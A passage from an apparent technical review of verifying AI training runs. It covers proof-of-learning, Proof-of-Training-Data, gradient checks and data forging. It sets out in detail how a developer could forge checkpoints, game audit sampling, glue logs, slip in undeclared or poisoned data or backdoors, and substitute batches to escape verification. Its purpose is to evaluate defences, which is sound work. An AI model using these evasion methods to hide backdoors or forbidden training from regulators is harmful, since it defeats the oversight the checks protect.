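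The attack also takes a lot of computation. Fang and colleagues measured this in forward passes, or single runs of the network to get its predictions. An honest training step takes about three. The attack takes at least 43n + 1 per step, where n is the number of rounds spent adjusting the images, so it saves computation only if the forged run is much shorter than an honest one. Zhang and colleagues also proposed making images that would move the weights all the way to the stolen model in one step, but neither team got this to work. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000, so altered images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates.

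Fang and colleagues then found a spoof that needs much less computation. The forger uses the same kind of false checkpoints but declares a learning rate close to zero, so the weights hardly change in a re-run, whatever data is used. The forger does no training, and each false checkpoint takes no more arithmetic than one forward pass. This spoof passed verification on both ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, even though the Verifier re-ran every segment with a tolerance of 0.8% of the distance between unrelated models.

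Forged training logs are a bigger problem for claims about training data than for disputes over ownership. A forged log can list any data, so a developer that had trained on forbidden text could list a clean dataset and pass every check. Someone who steals a model gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training, but a developer with an illegal dataset to hide might pay that much. A regulator therefore needs a scheme that stops forgeries even when they cost more than training.

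Fang and colleagues suggested a tolerance that shrinks with the update. If g is the logged change in the weights and g′ is the change in the re-run, the segment passes only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

When the re-run barely changes the weights, the permitted error is now also close to zero. With α = 1, this rule rejected both their own spoof and the one by Zhang and colleagues. An honest model trained at one hundredth of the usual learning rate still passed in all five trials.

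### Checking only the largest updates

To save computing power, Jia and colleagues proposed re-running only the Q segments in each epoch (one pass through the training data) in which the weights changed most. This was meant to catch a thief who trains a new network briefly, trains the stolen one a little further, and joins the two genuine logs. The only false step in the combined log would be the jump from one network to the other. In their tests, this jump was far larger than any honest update, so checking only the largest update in each epoch was enough to find it. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

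Fang and colleagues exploited this rule. Their forger knows Q and begins each epoch with Q genuine updates at a very high learning rate, which makes them the largest. It fills the rest of the epoch with points on a straight line. With Q = 5, the Verifier re-ran the five genuine updates every time and never checked the false ones. If the log records every step, the forger really trains for only five of the 390 steps in each epoch, or 1.3% of the honest work.

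Jia and colleagues foresaw this possibility and suggested adding some random checks. The same weakness affects any rule that selects segments by a feature the Prover controls, because the Prover can give that feature to honest segments and put the false ones elsewhere. A random draw made after the Prover has committed to the log avoids this weakness, but it can require many more re-runs.

### How many segments to re-run

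Suppose a log has N segments, of which F are false, and the Verifier re-runs n different segments chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − C(N − F, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n segments out of N. With a single false segment, this is simply n/N. The earlier rule, 1 − (1 − q)^n, applies when the sample is a small part of the whole. Here the sample can be most of the log, and the Verifier never needs to re-run the same segment twice.

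| False segments out of 1,000 | Re-runs for a 90% chance of detection | Share of the original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 205 | 20.5% |
| 1 | 900 | 90% |

For a run of 10^25 FLOP, 22 re-runs would take 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 70% of the compute used to train GPT-3. If only one segment were false, the Verifier would need 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and repeating the whole run would take little more.

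Shorter segments do not help against a log made by joining two others, because there is still only one false segment. If the log has 10,000 segments, the Verifier has to re-run 9,000 of them, still 90% of the compute, for a 90% chance of including the false one. A small amount of forbidden data can also fit into one segment. The 67.3 million tokens that Banaei and colleagues inserted into the OLMo stage would fill about 32 updates, and each segment of that stage has 1,000 updates. A Verifier would have to re-run 22 of the stage's 24 segments for a 90% chance of including the one with the inserted data.

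These figures are correct only if false segments always fail when the Verifier re-runs them and honest segments always pass. A false segment may pass if the Prover has replaced a batch with another that produces nearly the same update. Honest segments may fail because of hardware noise. If five out of 1,000 would, a Verifier who audits 22 segments would wrongly accuse an honest developer about 10% of the time, and one who audits 900 would almost always do so. The Verifier can prevent this by raising the tolerance, but that makes forgery easier.

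### Why nobody can prove such a scheme secure

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. One obstacle is the noise. They proved that there is a smallest tolerance that achieves any desired rate of accepting honest steps, but the Verifier can't calculate it without knowing how the noise is distributed, which depends on the chip, the software and the stage of training.

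The Verifier would also need a better way to choose segments. An audit that re-runs part of the log proves the whole log correct only if an error anywhere in it would cause at least one of the chosen segments to fail. To find such a set, researchers would have to work out which updates the final model depended on, or which could not have occurred if earlier ones were wrong. Optimisation researchers have studied similar questions for years without answering them.

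The hardest problem is that a forger who knows the final weights might be able to reach them using only genuine training steps and less compute than the original training. Anyone who trains a simple model to the end will reach its single best set of weights, but neural networks have many good solutions, and nobody knows whether knowing one of them reduces the compute needed to reach it.

Fang and colleagues tried three ways to find such a route. They first tested whether reordering the training examples could steer a new model towards the target, but no single example moved it closer. They then created artificial data, and found that getting closer to the target tended to conflict with the normal training objective. Finally, letting the forger manipulate the optimizer brought the model closer, but it was still far from the target after as much computing as an honest run. These failures suggest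 that such a route is hard to find, but they don't rule out a better method.

### Repeating a run exactly

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance by making two different chips produce identical weights. The chips calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between them. The remaining differences occur when a result lies nearly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one chip may round up and the other down. In these cases, the Prover logs the direction of rounding and the auditor copies it.

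This method reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. The tests covered the full training of ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Identical weights have identical hashes, so the auditor can compare hashes instead of measuring the distance between sets of weights. A forger could no longer rely on false checkpoints that are only close to the result of a re-run.

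Exact hashes also make disputes easy to settle. The Prover arranges the checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom level is calculated from the two below it and the top hash covers the entire run. If the auditor's top hash differs from the Prover's, the two parties compare hashes down the tree, halving the disputed stretch at each level. For 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the first segment on which they disagree. A judge then needs to re-run only that segment.

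This is a form of optimistic verification, in which the client accepts the result unless a check or a challenge shows it is wrong. The judge has little work to do, but in this version the auditor must repeat the whole run before making a challenge. That may suit a customer who already suspects a particular provider, but not a regulator that has to check every developer.

### Recovering the data from the log

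Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, reported that researchers had still not fixed the weakness in schemes based on re-running. Fang and colleagues' tolerance blocks the spoofs they tested, but there is no proof that it will block others. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for a feature that all practical forgeries share. They divided forgeries into those that manipulate the training algorithm, such as by using a near-zero learning rate, and those that fabricate data, such as by altering images. They argue that in both cases it is hard to work back from the log to realistic training data.

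Their Verifier takes a stretch of the log and generates artificial data that would move the weights from their values at the start of the stretch to their values at the end. It then trains new models on this data and tests them on real examples. If the log is genuine, the new models should be fairly accurate. The Prover does not have to reveal any training data. In their experiments, the method withstood the attacks that had broken earlier schemes, and it worked better with larger models and more complex datasets.

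However, the method was designed for ownership disputes and would be difficult to use in regulation. The Verifier compares the logs of rival claimants and awards the model to the one whose artificial data gives the highest accuracy. A regulator usually has only one log and nothing to compare it with. Even if that log yields realistic data, the original dataset could have included a few forbidden documents.

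### Comparing gradients

*OVIG* (June 2026) keeps the tolerance but changes what the Verifier measures. After re-running a segment, the committee calculates two gradients on the same batch, one at its own final weights and one at the weights the provider claims, and compares them number by number. Measuring gradients avoids operations in the weight update that can shrink the traces of tampering.

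To set the tolerance, the designers ran honest training on ten chip models and recorded how far the gradients differed. They kept a profile of these differences, including the median and the 90th percentile, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. For the attack tests, they multiplied every value in the profile by three. Even without this margin, the check rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps.

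The designers first tried simple forms of cheating, such as skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients or calculating at lower precision, and the check caught every case. They then tested an adaptive attack by a provider that knows the tolerance. The provider chooses examples on which the model's first choice only just beats its second, and tries to make the model switch. It adds a small amount of another gradient, which favours the second choice, to the correct gradient and searches for the largest amount that will still pass the check.

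Without any check, the attack succeeded on 86% of the chosen examples for Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, and on all of them for two smaller models. It never succeeded with the gradient check, and the largest addition that passed was about a millionth the size of the full attack. Ordinary performance tests would not have been enough to detect the attack. In a separate experiment, it changed all ten targeted predictions of an image classifier but lowered the classifier's overall accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

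For the comparison with proof-of-learning, the designers calibrated a distance-based check on the same honest runs. On Qwen3-4B, the attack failed against this check when segments were one step long, but succeeded 31% of the time at 400 steps and every time at 2,000. The gradient check stopped the attack at every length. Long segments make the scheme practical because the provider stores fewer checkpoints. For a run of a million steps, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. If a committee of five re-runs 5% of the segments, total computation rises by 14.3%.

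However, the perfect detection rates apply only to segments that the committee re-runs. That run has 500 segments of 2,000 steps each, and the committee re-runs 25 of them. A provider who tampers with only one segment is caught 5% of the time, so by the earlier deterrence formula the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain from cheating. The scheme requires a deposit from the provider, which would be about $493 for this job. That may deter a contractor from skipping work on a small job, but a developer hiding a backdoor or an illegal dataset could have far more to gain.

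False alarms may also be more common in practice. When the designers calibrated the tolerance on one dataset and trained on another, the check rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments. At that rate, an audit of 25 segments would fail an honest provider about 24% of the time. The scheme also requires an honest majority on the committee and does not keep the training data private during an audit. Its designers excluded attacks on the optimizer's internal state.

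### How far the tests are from a frontier run

All these experiments are small by the standards of current AI development.

| Work | Largest model | What the team trained |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues; Fang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | The whole network, on 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million weights | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare's text |
| *OVIG* | Qwen3-4B, 4 billion weights | In the cost estimates, 24.9 million of the weights |

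*OVIG*'s cost figures imply that its million-step run would take about 33 hours on a single RTX 4090, a gaming chip. Training the largest version of Olmo 3 took about 1.4 million chip-hours, more than 40,000 times as many, on much faster chips. Even that run used less than 10^25 FLOP.

If a run of 10^25 FLOP had 1,000 segments, re-running one of them would take about 290 H100s a day at 40% utilisation. The 22 re-runs needed to catch a Prover who had falsified a tenth of the log would take about 6,400 H100-days. A government could afford this, but it would need a cluster large enough to hold the model, along with the developer's software, data and checkpoints. It would also need a tolerance suited to the noise in a run spread over thousands of chips, which none of these experiments measured.

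## Testing whether the declared dataset produced the model

A developer who trained on forbidden text but declares a clean dataset must supply checkpoints that appear to lead from the clean data to the finished model. Re-running a training segment can show that its checkpoints are false, but re-runs take a lot of compute, and a Prover can confine the deception to a few segments. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for tests that need little enough compute to apply to every segment. They also wanted to stop a Prover from finding a second dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training.

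### Proof-of-Training-Data

They called the problem Proof-of-Training-Data. Suppose a Prover trains a model on the dataset D* and obtains the weights W*. A valid protocol has to meet two conditions:

- If the Prover declares D*, the Verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the Prover declares any other dataset for W*, the Verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half.

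Testing whether the declared dataset produced the model is harder than proof-of-learning, which only has to stop forgeries that take less compute than honest training. Here the forger may spend any feasible amount of compute, even many times what the original run used. The forger also did the real training run, so it has the true data, the settings and every checkpoint.

A Prover could forge a training record with almost no work, for example by presenting W* as the random starting weights and claiming that training took no steps. The protocol therefore has to restrict which runs a Prover may declare, and the Verifier has to confirm that the checkpoints came from a permitted run.

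Choi and colleagues show that their protocol defeats the attacks on proof-of-learning that others had published by 2023, along with some new ones, but they do not prove that it meets the definition. They accept that any audit that uses much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a difference of only a few data points between the declared dataset and the real one. A more realistic goal is to detect that a Prover added a certain percentage of data from an undeclared source.

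### A random seed computed from the data

Choi and colleagues take two choices away from the Prover: the starting weights and the order of the data. The Prover has to fix the whole dataset before training and compute a seed from it:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, and ∘ means joining end to end. The Prover chooses the 32-bit number r so that it can repeat a run with a different seed. Public random-number generators turn s into the starting weights and the data order. The Prover leaves the last points in this order out of training, and the Verifier later uses them for comparison.

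Changing a single letter in one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the entire order of the training data. This blocks the attack by Zhang and colleagues, whose forger altered training images to suit particular false checkpoints. Altering an image would now reshuffle the data, so the forger would no longer know what weights the model would have when it trained on that image. Because the seed sets the order, a forger also cannot arrange genuine examples to steer the model towards a target. The Verifier needs only the hashes of the data points to recompute the seed and check the starting weights.

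A forger can still try different values of r, of which there are about 4.3 billion for each dataset, but has to train from each new start to find out where it leads. Choi and colleagues argue informally that almost no start will lead close to a chosen target. A hidden layer of 100 units can be rearranged in about 10^158 ways without changing what the network computes. Training treats all these arrangements alike, so a random start is equally likely to end at any rearranged version of a given final model. If the versions lie far apart, the forger has almost no chance of landing near the right one. Choi and colleagues do not settle when the versions lie far apart, and they mention exceptions, such as a simple linear model, where every start leads to nearly the same weights.

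Another possible loophole is data that would push the weights in the same direction regardless of their current values. As of 2023, nobody knew how to make such data.

### What the model has just seen

To check the data order and the checkpoints, the Verifier relies on a temporary effect of training. Just after a model has trained on a piece of text, it predicts that text slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues call this memorisation and measure it as

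M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d),

where the loss is the model's prediction error with the weights W. If the loss averages 3.20 on held-out text and is 3.15 on a document d, then M is 0.05. The change from one checkpoint to the next shows the effect more clearly:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

A document from segment i should show a jump at checkpoint Wᵢ, and other documents should not.

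They tested this on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text over 18,000 updates. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, which divided the data into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. On average, memorisation of a segment peaked at the checkpoint saved right after training on it and then faded gradually. The peaks disappeared when they paired the checkpoints with the wrong data order.

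Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 70 million, 410 million and a billion weights from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI published with the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models. In the billion-weight model, a sample of 0.1% of the data was enough to show it. In the smallest model, it had nearly vanished by the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

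The Verifier can therefore test the order by sampling points that the Prover claims to have used in segment i and counting how many have a larger jump than the median training point. If the order is false, about half of them will, and the probability that at least 600 out of 1,000 will is less than one in a billion. The test can show only which segment a point belongs to, not its exact position, so the Prover has to save at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data.

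### Glued and interpolated checkpoints

A Prover who has trained a model on forbidden data could submit a record that begins with checkpoints from a clean run and ends with checkpoints from the forbidden one. Re-running randomly chosen segments would probably miss the join. Choi and colleagues simulated this by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights changed abruptly at the join, as Jia and colleagues had found in smaller networks. Memorisation also differed. A genuine checkpoint fits data from earlier segments slightly better than held-out text, but the checkpoints after the join fit data from before it no better than held-out text.

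The Prover can avoid the abrupt change by filling the gap with weighted averages of the two models, much as the attacks on proof-of-learning used straight lines of false checkpoints. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 normally up to the fifth checkpoint, then interpolated in a straight line to its final weights. They spaced the false checkpoints so that the loss on held-out text fell exactly as in an honest run. Testing a 1% sample of the data still exposed the forgery, because the false checkpoints had not memorised the segments that supposedly produced them. A similar line between the 67th and 80th checkpoints of the billion-weight Pythia model also failed the test.

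An adaptive Prover could respond by briefly training each false checkpoint on the segment it is supposed to have learned. Choi and colleagues expected this to move the weights by a suspicious amount, but did not report testing it.

### How much declared data the Prover skipped

A Prover may also claim to have used more data than it did. A company might say it included safety training when it didn't, or it might skip some declared data to make room for forbidden data. The Verifier looks at the points with the smallest jumps to estimate how much of the declared data is missing.

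It first finds the threshold below which the lowest 10% of held-out points fall. Points that the model did train on should rarely fall so low, but skipped points should behave like held-out ones. Let κ be the fraction of the segment that the Prover skipped, and let F be the fraction of a group of points that fall below the threshold. Then

F(segment) = κ · F(held-out) + (1 − κ) · F(trained).

The last term cannot be negative, so

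κ ≤ λ = F(segment) / F(held-out).

If 3% of the declared points fall below the threshold, λ is 3/10, and the Prover skipped at most about 30% of the segment.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 runs with 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data removed. Using 1% of the data and 20 random seeds, they could consistently distinguish an untouched segment from one missing only 5% of its data. The method also worked on the two larger Pythia models, but for the smallest, λ was too high to be useful even when nothing was missing. The Verifier treats a high λ as a reason to re-run the segment, not as proof that data are missing.

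The estimate is least reliable when trained points almost never fall below the threshold. Then λ is close to κ, and sampling error can push it below the true figure, as happened in some of the experiments. The derivation also assumes that the Prover skips points at random. A Prover who knows the test could skip documents that closely resemble others in the segment. The model would probably improve on these even without training on them, so λ would be too low.

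The guarantee weakens as the segment gets longer. With 5,000 updates between checkpoints, λ was about 0.05 for an honest run of the billion-weight Pythia model. The Verifier could therefore rule out that the Prover had skipped more than about 5% of the data, but could not rule out smaller omissions.

### Undeclared data

The easiest way to pass all these tests is to train on the declared data exactly as declared and add the forbidden data. The Verifier can measure memorisation only for text it has, and the forbidden text is not in the transcript.

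Choi and colleagues simulated such additions in the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run. They added either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of GitHub code (about 25 million tokens). The memorisation test showed no difference, even for the 50% addition, but the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments. When they re-ran the altered segments on the declared data alone, the results were further from the logged checkpoints than hardware noise could explain. Re-runs also detected extra data equal to 1/32 of a segment in the smallest Pythia model.

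The Prover has several ways to avoid an unusually large weight change:

- It can drop as much declared data as it adds, but then λ rises if the amount is large enough.
- It can spread the additions evenly over the run so that no segment stands out. Every segment is then false, and a few random re-runs should find one.
- It can secretly lower the learning rate in the affected segments to shrink the weight changes. Choi and colleagues left open whether this is possible without harming the model.
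- It can add a modest amount of data to only a few segments. None of the defences would reliably detect that.

These methods therefore suit rules about large shares of the data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the example of an agreement that limits code to 5% of a model's training data, to prevent AI systems from automating AI research. A Prover who wanted 10% would have to hide code making up about 5% of the entire run. If the Prover spread that code evenly, every segment would contain about as much undeclared code as Choi and colleagues detected in one segment.

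Choi and colleagues' protocol may not catch violations of a rule against a particular kind of document. They state that it cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a specific input triggers. A backdoor may need very little data. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 paper by Souly, Rando and colleagues, which found that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs is nearly constant, so the poisoned fraction shrinks as training sets grow. If the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted were spread evenly over the OLMo stage, their share of each segment would be less than a twentieth of the smallest addition in Choi and colleagues' tests.

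The Prover can also insert a backdoor by making small changes directly to the weights. If the changes are no larger than the noise in an honest re-run, they fall within the tolerance and the re-run does not reveal them.

### The full check and its cost

The Verifier combines the tests as follows:

1. It recomputes the seed from the hashes of the data and checks the starting weights.
2. For every segment, it samples 1% of the points and tests the data order, the share of skipped data, the trend of the loss on held-out text and the size of the weight change.
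3. It re-runs every segment that looks suspicious, plus a few random ones in case the Prover has tampered with all of them.
4. It investigates or rejects the transcript if a re-run ends too far from the logged checkpoint.

The sampling in the second step adds about 1.3% to the compute used for training. The Verifier calculates the loss on points from the segment at two checkpoints, and then on equal numbers of other training points and held-out points. That makes four calculations for 1% of the data. Each takes about a third of the arithmetic of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or 1.33%.

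For a run of 10^25 FLOP, this comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,900 days on one H100 at 40% utilisation. If the log has 1,000 segments and one of them is false, re-running enough random segments to have a 90% chance of including it would take almost 70 times as much compute. The tests that need little compute cover all 1,000 segments, so they save a lot of compute in detecting glued and interpolated logs.

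The 1.3% does not include re-runs. The number of re-runs the Verifier needs depends on the thresholds for a suspicious weight change or loss curve, which Choi and colleagues left to later work. Each re-run takes 0.1% of the training compute if the log has 1,000 segments, but 5.6% if it has 18, as in the GPT-2 experiment. The Verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the training. Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover could instead re-run a chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints at closer intervals. The Verifier would then repeat the whole procedure on these shorter segments until one was short enough for it to re-run.

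### Training without a fixed dataset

A Prover cannot compute the seed before a reinforcement-learning run, because the model writes much of the training text during the run. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the same limitation. Without a fixed seed and order, a Prover has much more freedom to construct a log with invented answers that steer the weights where it wants them.

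This gap is more serious in 2026 than it was in 2023, because developers now routinely finish their models with reinforcement learning. The protocol could still cover most of the compute in a run like that of Olmo 3, which spent about 47 of its 56 days on stages whose text the developer could fix in advance. Choi and colleagues allow a series of datasets, each with its own seed, so the run can move from general text to mathematics and code. Within a stage, the order can follow a randomised curriculum, for example from easier to harder examples, as long as the seed and not the developer determines the exact order.

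But customers use the model that comes out of the last stage. If the Verifier can check the log only up to the start of reinforcement learning, a developer can do the forbidden training after that point. The data from this stage also matter in their own right. Scher counts high-quality reinforcement learning environments among the data that advance AI capabilities and whose spread the parties to an international agreement might want to prevent.

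Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could check how the new data was created and rule out methods that would make an attack easier. The Verifier would need to inspect both the data and the code that generates it.

### Malicious training code

Choi and colleagues considered false data, starting weights and checkpoints, but the Verifier also has to use the Prover's code to re-run a segment. Baker and colleagues point out that this code could be part of the fraud. A Prover could hide the encoded final weights in the training data and write "training" code that copies them into the model. A re-run would then reproduce the logged checkpoint perfectly, although no learning had taken place. Random data order and memorisation tests might defeat this trick, but Baker and colleagues think a Verifier may also need to inspect the code.

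Their main proposal is to require the code to have the structure of ordinary training:

gᵢ = ∇L(f(Xᵢ; Wᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

The network f makes predictions for the batch Xᵢ, the loss L measures their error, and gᵢ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. The update rule u may use only gradients from step i and earlier steps. It must also be simple, for example short enough to write in 10,000 characters of Python.

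The Verifier runs each function in isolation and passes results between them itself, so the update rule never sees the data and cannot copy weights out of them. The Verifier can also calculate the gradient with its own software and compare the results. The developer can then hide anything elaborate only in the network and the loss function, so human or AI reviewers can concentrate on these. Baker and colleagues consider this review easier than finding backdoors in software generally. The code only has to behave properly on the data in the transcript, whereas ordinary software has to be checked for every possible input.

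Code in this form may run more slowly, so the Prover may have to submit a second, faster version for calculating how many chip-hours the run should have taken. The Verifier would check that both versions give similar results. The Prover could also cheat by padding the fast version with calculations it never performed and using the chip-hours they appear to account for on a secret run.

### Further constraints on a forger

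Baker and colleagues also list checks a Verifier could add to re-runs. The table shows those that go furthest beyond the 2023 protocol and the kind of cheating each would make harder.

| What the Verifier checks | What becomes harder |
|---|---|
| Chip accounting leaves little compute beyond the declared run | Spending a lot of compute on a forged log |
| Re-runs also reproduce values inside the network and the optimizer's state | Reaching the right weights by a different route |
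| The declared run reproduces values that secure chips or network taps recorded | Inventing a run afterwards |
| Some results depend on a number the Verifier supplied during the run | Writing or revising the log afterwards |
| Successive checkpoints improve at the rate expected for the model's size and data | Inserting checkpoints from another run |
| Gradients from different batches are not nearly identical | Using data or a loss function built to pull the weights towards a target |
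| Changing the data, weights or algorithm changes the result as expected | Using code that ignores its data |

The first of these changes the problem most. Proof-of-Training-Data is demanding because it allows the forger any feasible amount of compute. If chip accounting shows that the Prover had no large amount of compute to spare, the forger has at most about as much compute as the declared run would have taken, and the task becomes much closer to proof-of-learning. The Verifier then relies on having found all of the Prover's chips.

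Baker and colleagues do not know which combination of checks would rule out forgery. The checks all rely on experience of how training normally goes, so someone may find a new way around them.

### Tests since 2023

Few researchers have tested the protocol itself. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there had been only limited experiments, and in 2026 Scher still considered the methods not ready for use. The best new evidence is about the memory effect the protocol relies on.

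Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this effect to test whether one model derives from another. They measured how well the possible derivative predicts a sample of training texts and correlated this with the order in which the original model was trained on them. They tested models with 1 to 12 billion weights and datasets of 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The correlations were mostly tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but they were clearly detectable with up to a million short passages. In one OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens.

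The method also revealed a false statement about training data. According to its documentation, the model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicate documents, but the test strongly indicated that it was trained on the original version. A correlation as strong as the one observed would occur by chance with a probability of about 10^−60.

This was probably a labelling mistake rather than an attempt to defeat the test. But a dishonest developer could take a finished model, rank any collection of text by how well the model predicts it, and declare that ranking as the training order. The seed computed from the data would prevent this, because the developer could no longer choose the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues also suggest that a developer could protect secrets by disclosing only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles, and letting an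 outsider run the test on that part. This can confirm that the model saw the disclosed articles but reveals nothing about the rest of the data.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a related trace in a model's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes text. After a model was fine-tuned on six datasets in turn, its average activations for each dataset lined up in order from never seen to most recently seen. Later training on a mixture of the data did not erase the pattern. A Verifier might be able to use this alongside the loss, but would still need samples of the text in question.

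In September 2026, Liu and Sharma made the most direct comparison, testing their own system against the statistical approach of Choi and colleagues by inserting, removing and replacing training data. The statistical approach could not reliably detect added data, as its designers had said. Liu and Sharma's system, which records every update and repeats a random 1% of them, detected all three kinds of tampering with near certainty at the amounts used in published poisoning attacks. It lengthened training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion weights.

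Their system is more demanding for the Prover because it has to run throughout training, whereas Choi and colleagues' method needs only data and checkpoints that the developer has saved. It also relies on the Prover being unable to forge the recording software. Liu and Sharma spread their insertions evenly over the run, but tampering confined to 10 updates has only about a 10% chance of coinciding with a repeated update under the sampling rule. The chance is 27.5% for the roughly 32 updates that Banaei and colleagues' insertions would fill.

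Small deceptions also got past a test on much smaller networks. In November 2026, *SciCheck* reported that its checks rejected every run with reversed gradients or poisoned labels. The checks accepted 31–47% of runs at the mildest level of fabrication and none at the highest.

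## Passing off one dataset as another

A developer may try to hide that it trained on a single record. Suppose a publisher correctly accuses it of training on one of the publisher's articles. The developer could respond with its genuine training transcript, but replace each batch that contained the article with another batch that has almost the same gradient. A Verifier who re-runs the step then gets almost the same weights. Researchers call this data forging. Unlike the spoofs in earlier sections, it needs no false checkpoints, so the starting weights, the loss curve and the size of the updates all look normal.

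### Finding a substitute batch

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduced the idea. Machine unlearning means removing a record's influence from a trained model, for example after someone withdraws consent. A developer could use a forged transcript to claim that it had retrained the model without the record when it had not.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used forging against membership inference, which is a statistical test of whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They proposed that an accused developer could present a forged transcript as a "proof of repudiation". For each update whose batch contained the record, the developer does the following:

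1. It loads the logged weights and calculates the gradient of the real batch.
2. It draws candidate batches at random from the rest of the training data (200 in the experiments).
3. It calculates the gradient of each candidate.
4. It writes the candidate with the closest gradient into the transcript.

This can work because a gradient is an average over the batch, and averages of large samples from the same source tend to be similar. It also takes little compute. If a document appeared once in the OLMo stage of 23,852 updates, the forger would need about 200 extra gradient calculations, less than 1% of the work of that stage.

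Kong and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers. They counted a forgery as successful if training on the forged batches produced a model close to the original and the membership tests gave the same result for both models. Forgery succeeded for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. It fails for unusual records because no combination of the remaining data has a similar gradient.

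If forging works, a transcript that passes verification shows only that the declared data could have produced the model. The Verifier could re-run every step successfully and still not know whether the developer had trained on the record.

### Telling a forgery from hardware noise

But Kong and colleagues did not test whether a Verifier could distinguish the forged steps from honest ones. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* by comparing forging errors with hardware noise. They trained four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights on tables, images and film reviews. To measure the noise, they repeated each logged step ten times and recorded the largest distance from the logged weights. They then ran the published forging attacks on the same logs.

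| Number format | Largest error in honest re-runs on the same type of chip | Error when the forger replaces the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 10^−6 | at least 10,000 times the noise |
| float16 (16-bit) | 7 × 10^−5 | at least 10,000 times the noise |
| bfloat16 (16-bit, less precise) | 6 × 10^−4 | about 100 times the noise |

A Verifier who knows the noise level can easily detect forgeries that replace the whole batch. But a developer accused over one record can keep the rest of the batch and replace only that record. In 32-bit training, the error from these single-record forgeries ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the noise. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than the noise and otherwise about ten times as large.

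A forger can easily replace one appearance of a record if the model already predicts the record well, because a record with low loss contributes little to the gradient. Early in training, losses are high and good substitutes are hard to find. The forger has to replace every appearance of the record, so a record used in 20 epochs gives the Verifier 20 chances to find a large error.

To use those chances, the Verifier has to re-run the forged steps, and the transcript does not show which steps are forged. If 20 of the 12,000 updates in a log were forged, the Verifier would have to re-run a random sample of about 11% of the updates for a 90% chance of including a forged one, and far more if the record appeared only once. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that proving what data a model was trained on requires repeating every step, which may be impossible for large models.

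The Verifier also has to choose how much error to tolerate. In one example, a Verifier measures noise of 10^−8 on its own RTX 4090 and uses that as the limit. An honest developer who trained on a V100 could produce errors of 10^−6 and fail the check. Raising the limit to accept this developer would also let some forgeries through. Baluta and colleagues had earlier argued for allowing no error, but that works only if the Verifier has the same type of chip and software that the developer used.

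Several conditions in frontier training favour a forger. Developers commonly train large language models in bfloat16 or lower precision, with very large batches. In the OLMo stage, a document that fills one chunk makes up 1/512 of its batch. The Verifier may also have a checkpoint only every 1,000 updates, so the noise from those updates could hide one small forged step. Suliman and colleagues showed that existing forgeries of whole batches are detectable on small models, but nobody has shown the same for one document in a frontier run.

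### Whether two batches can have the same gradient

A forger could escape any tolerance by finding a different batch with exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks, which are the simplest kind, Suliman and colleagues proved that this is impossible when each batch contains one record. With larger batches, it can be possible. Let d be the number of values in each record, b the number of records in the batch and h the number of units in the network's first hidden layer. There are infinitely many ways to alter the batch without changing its gradient if

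db > h(d + b).

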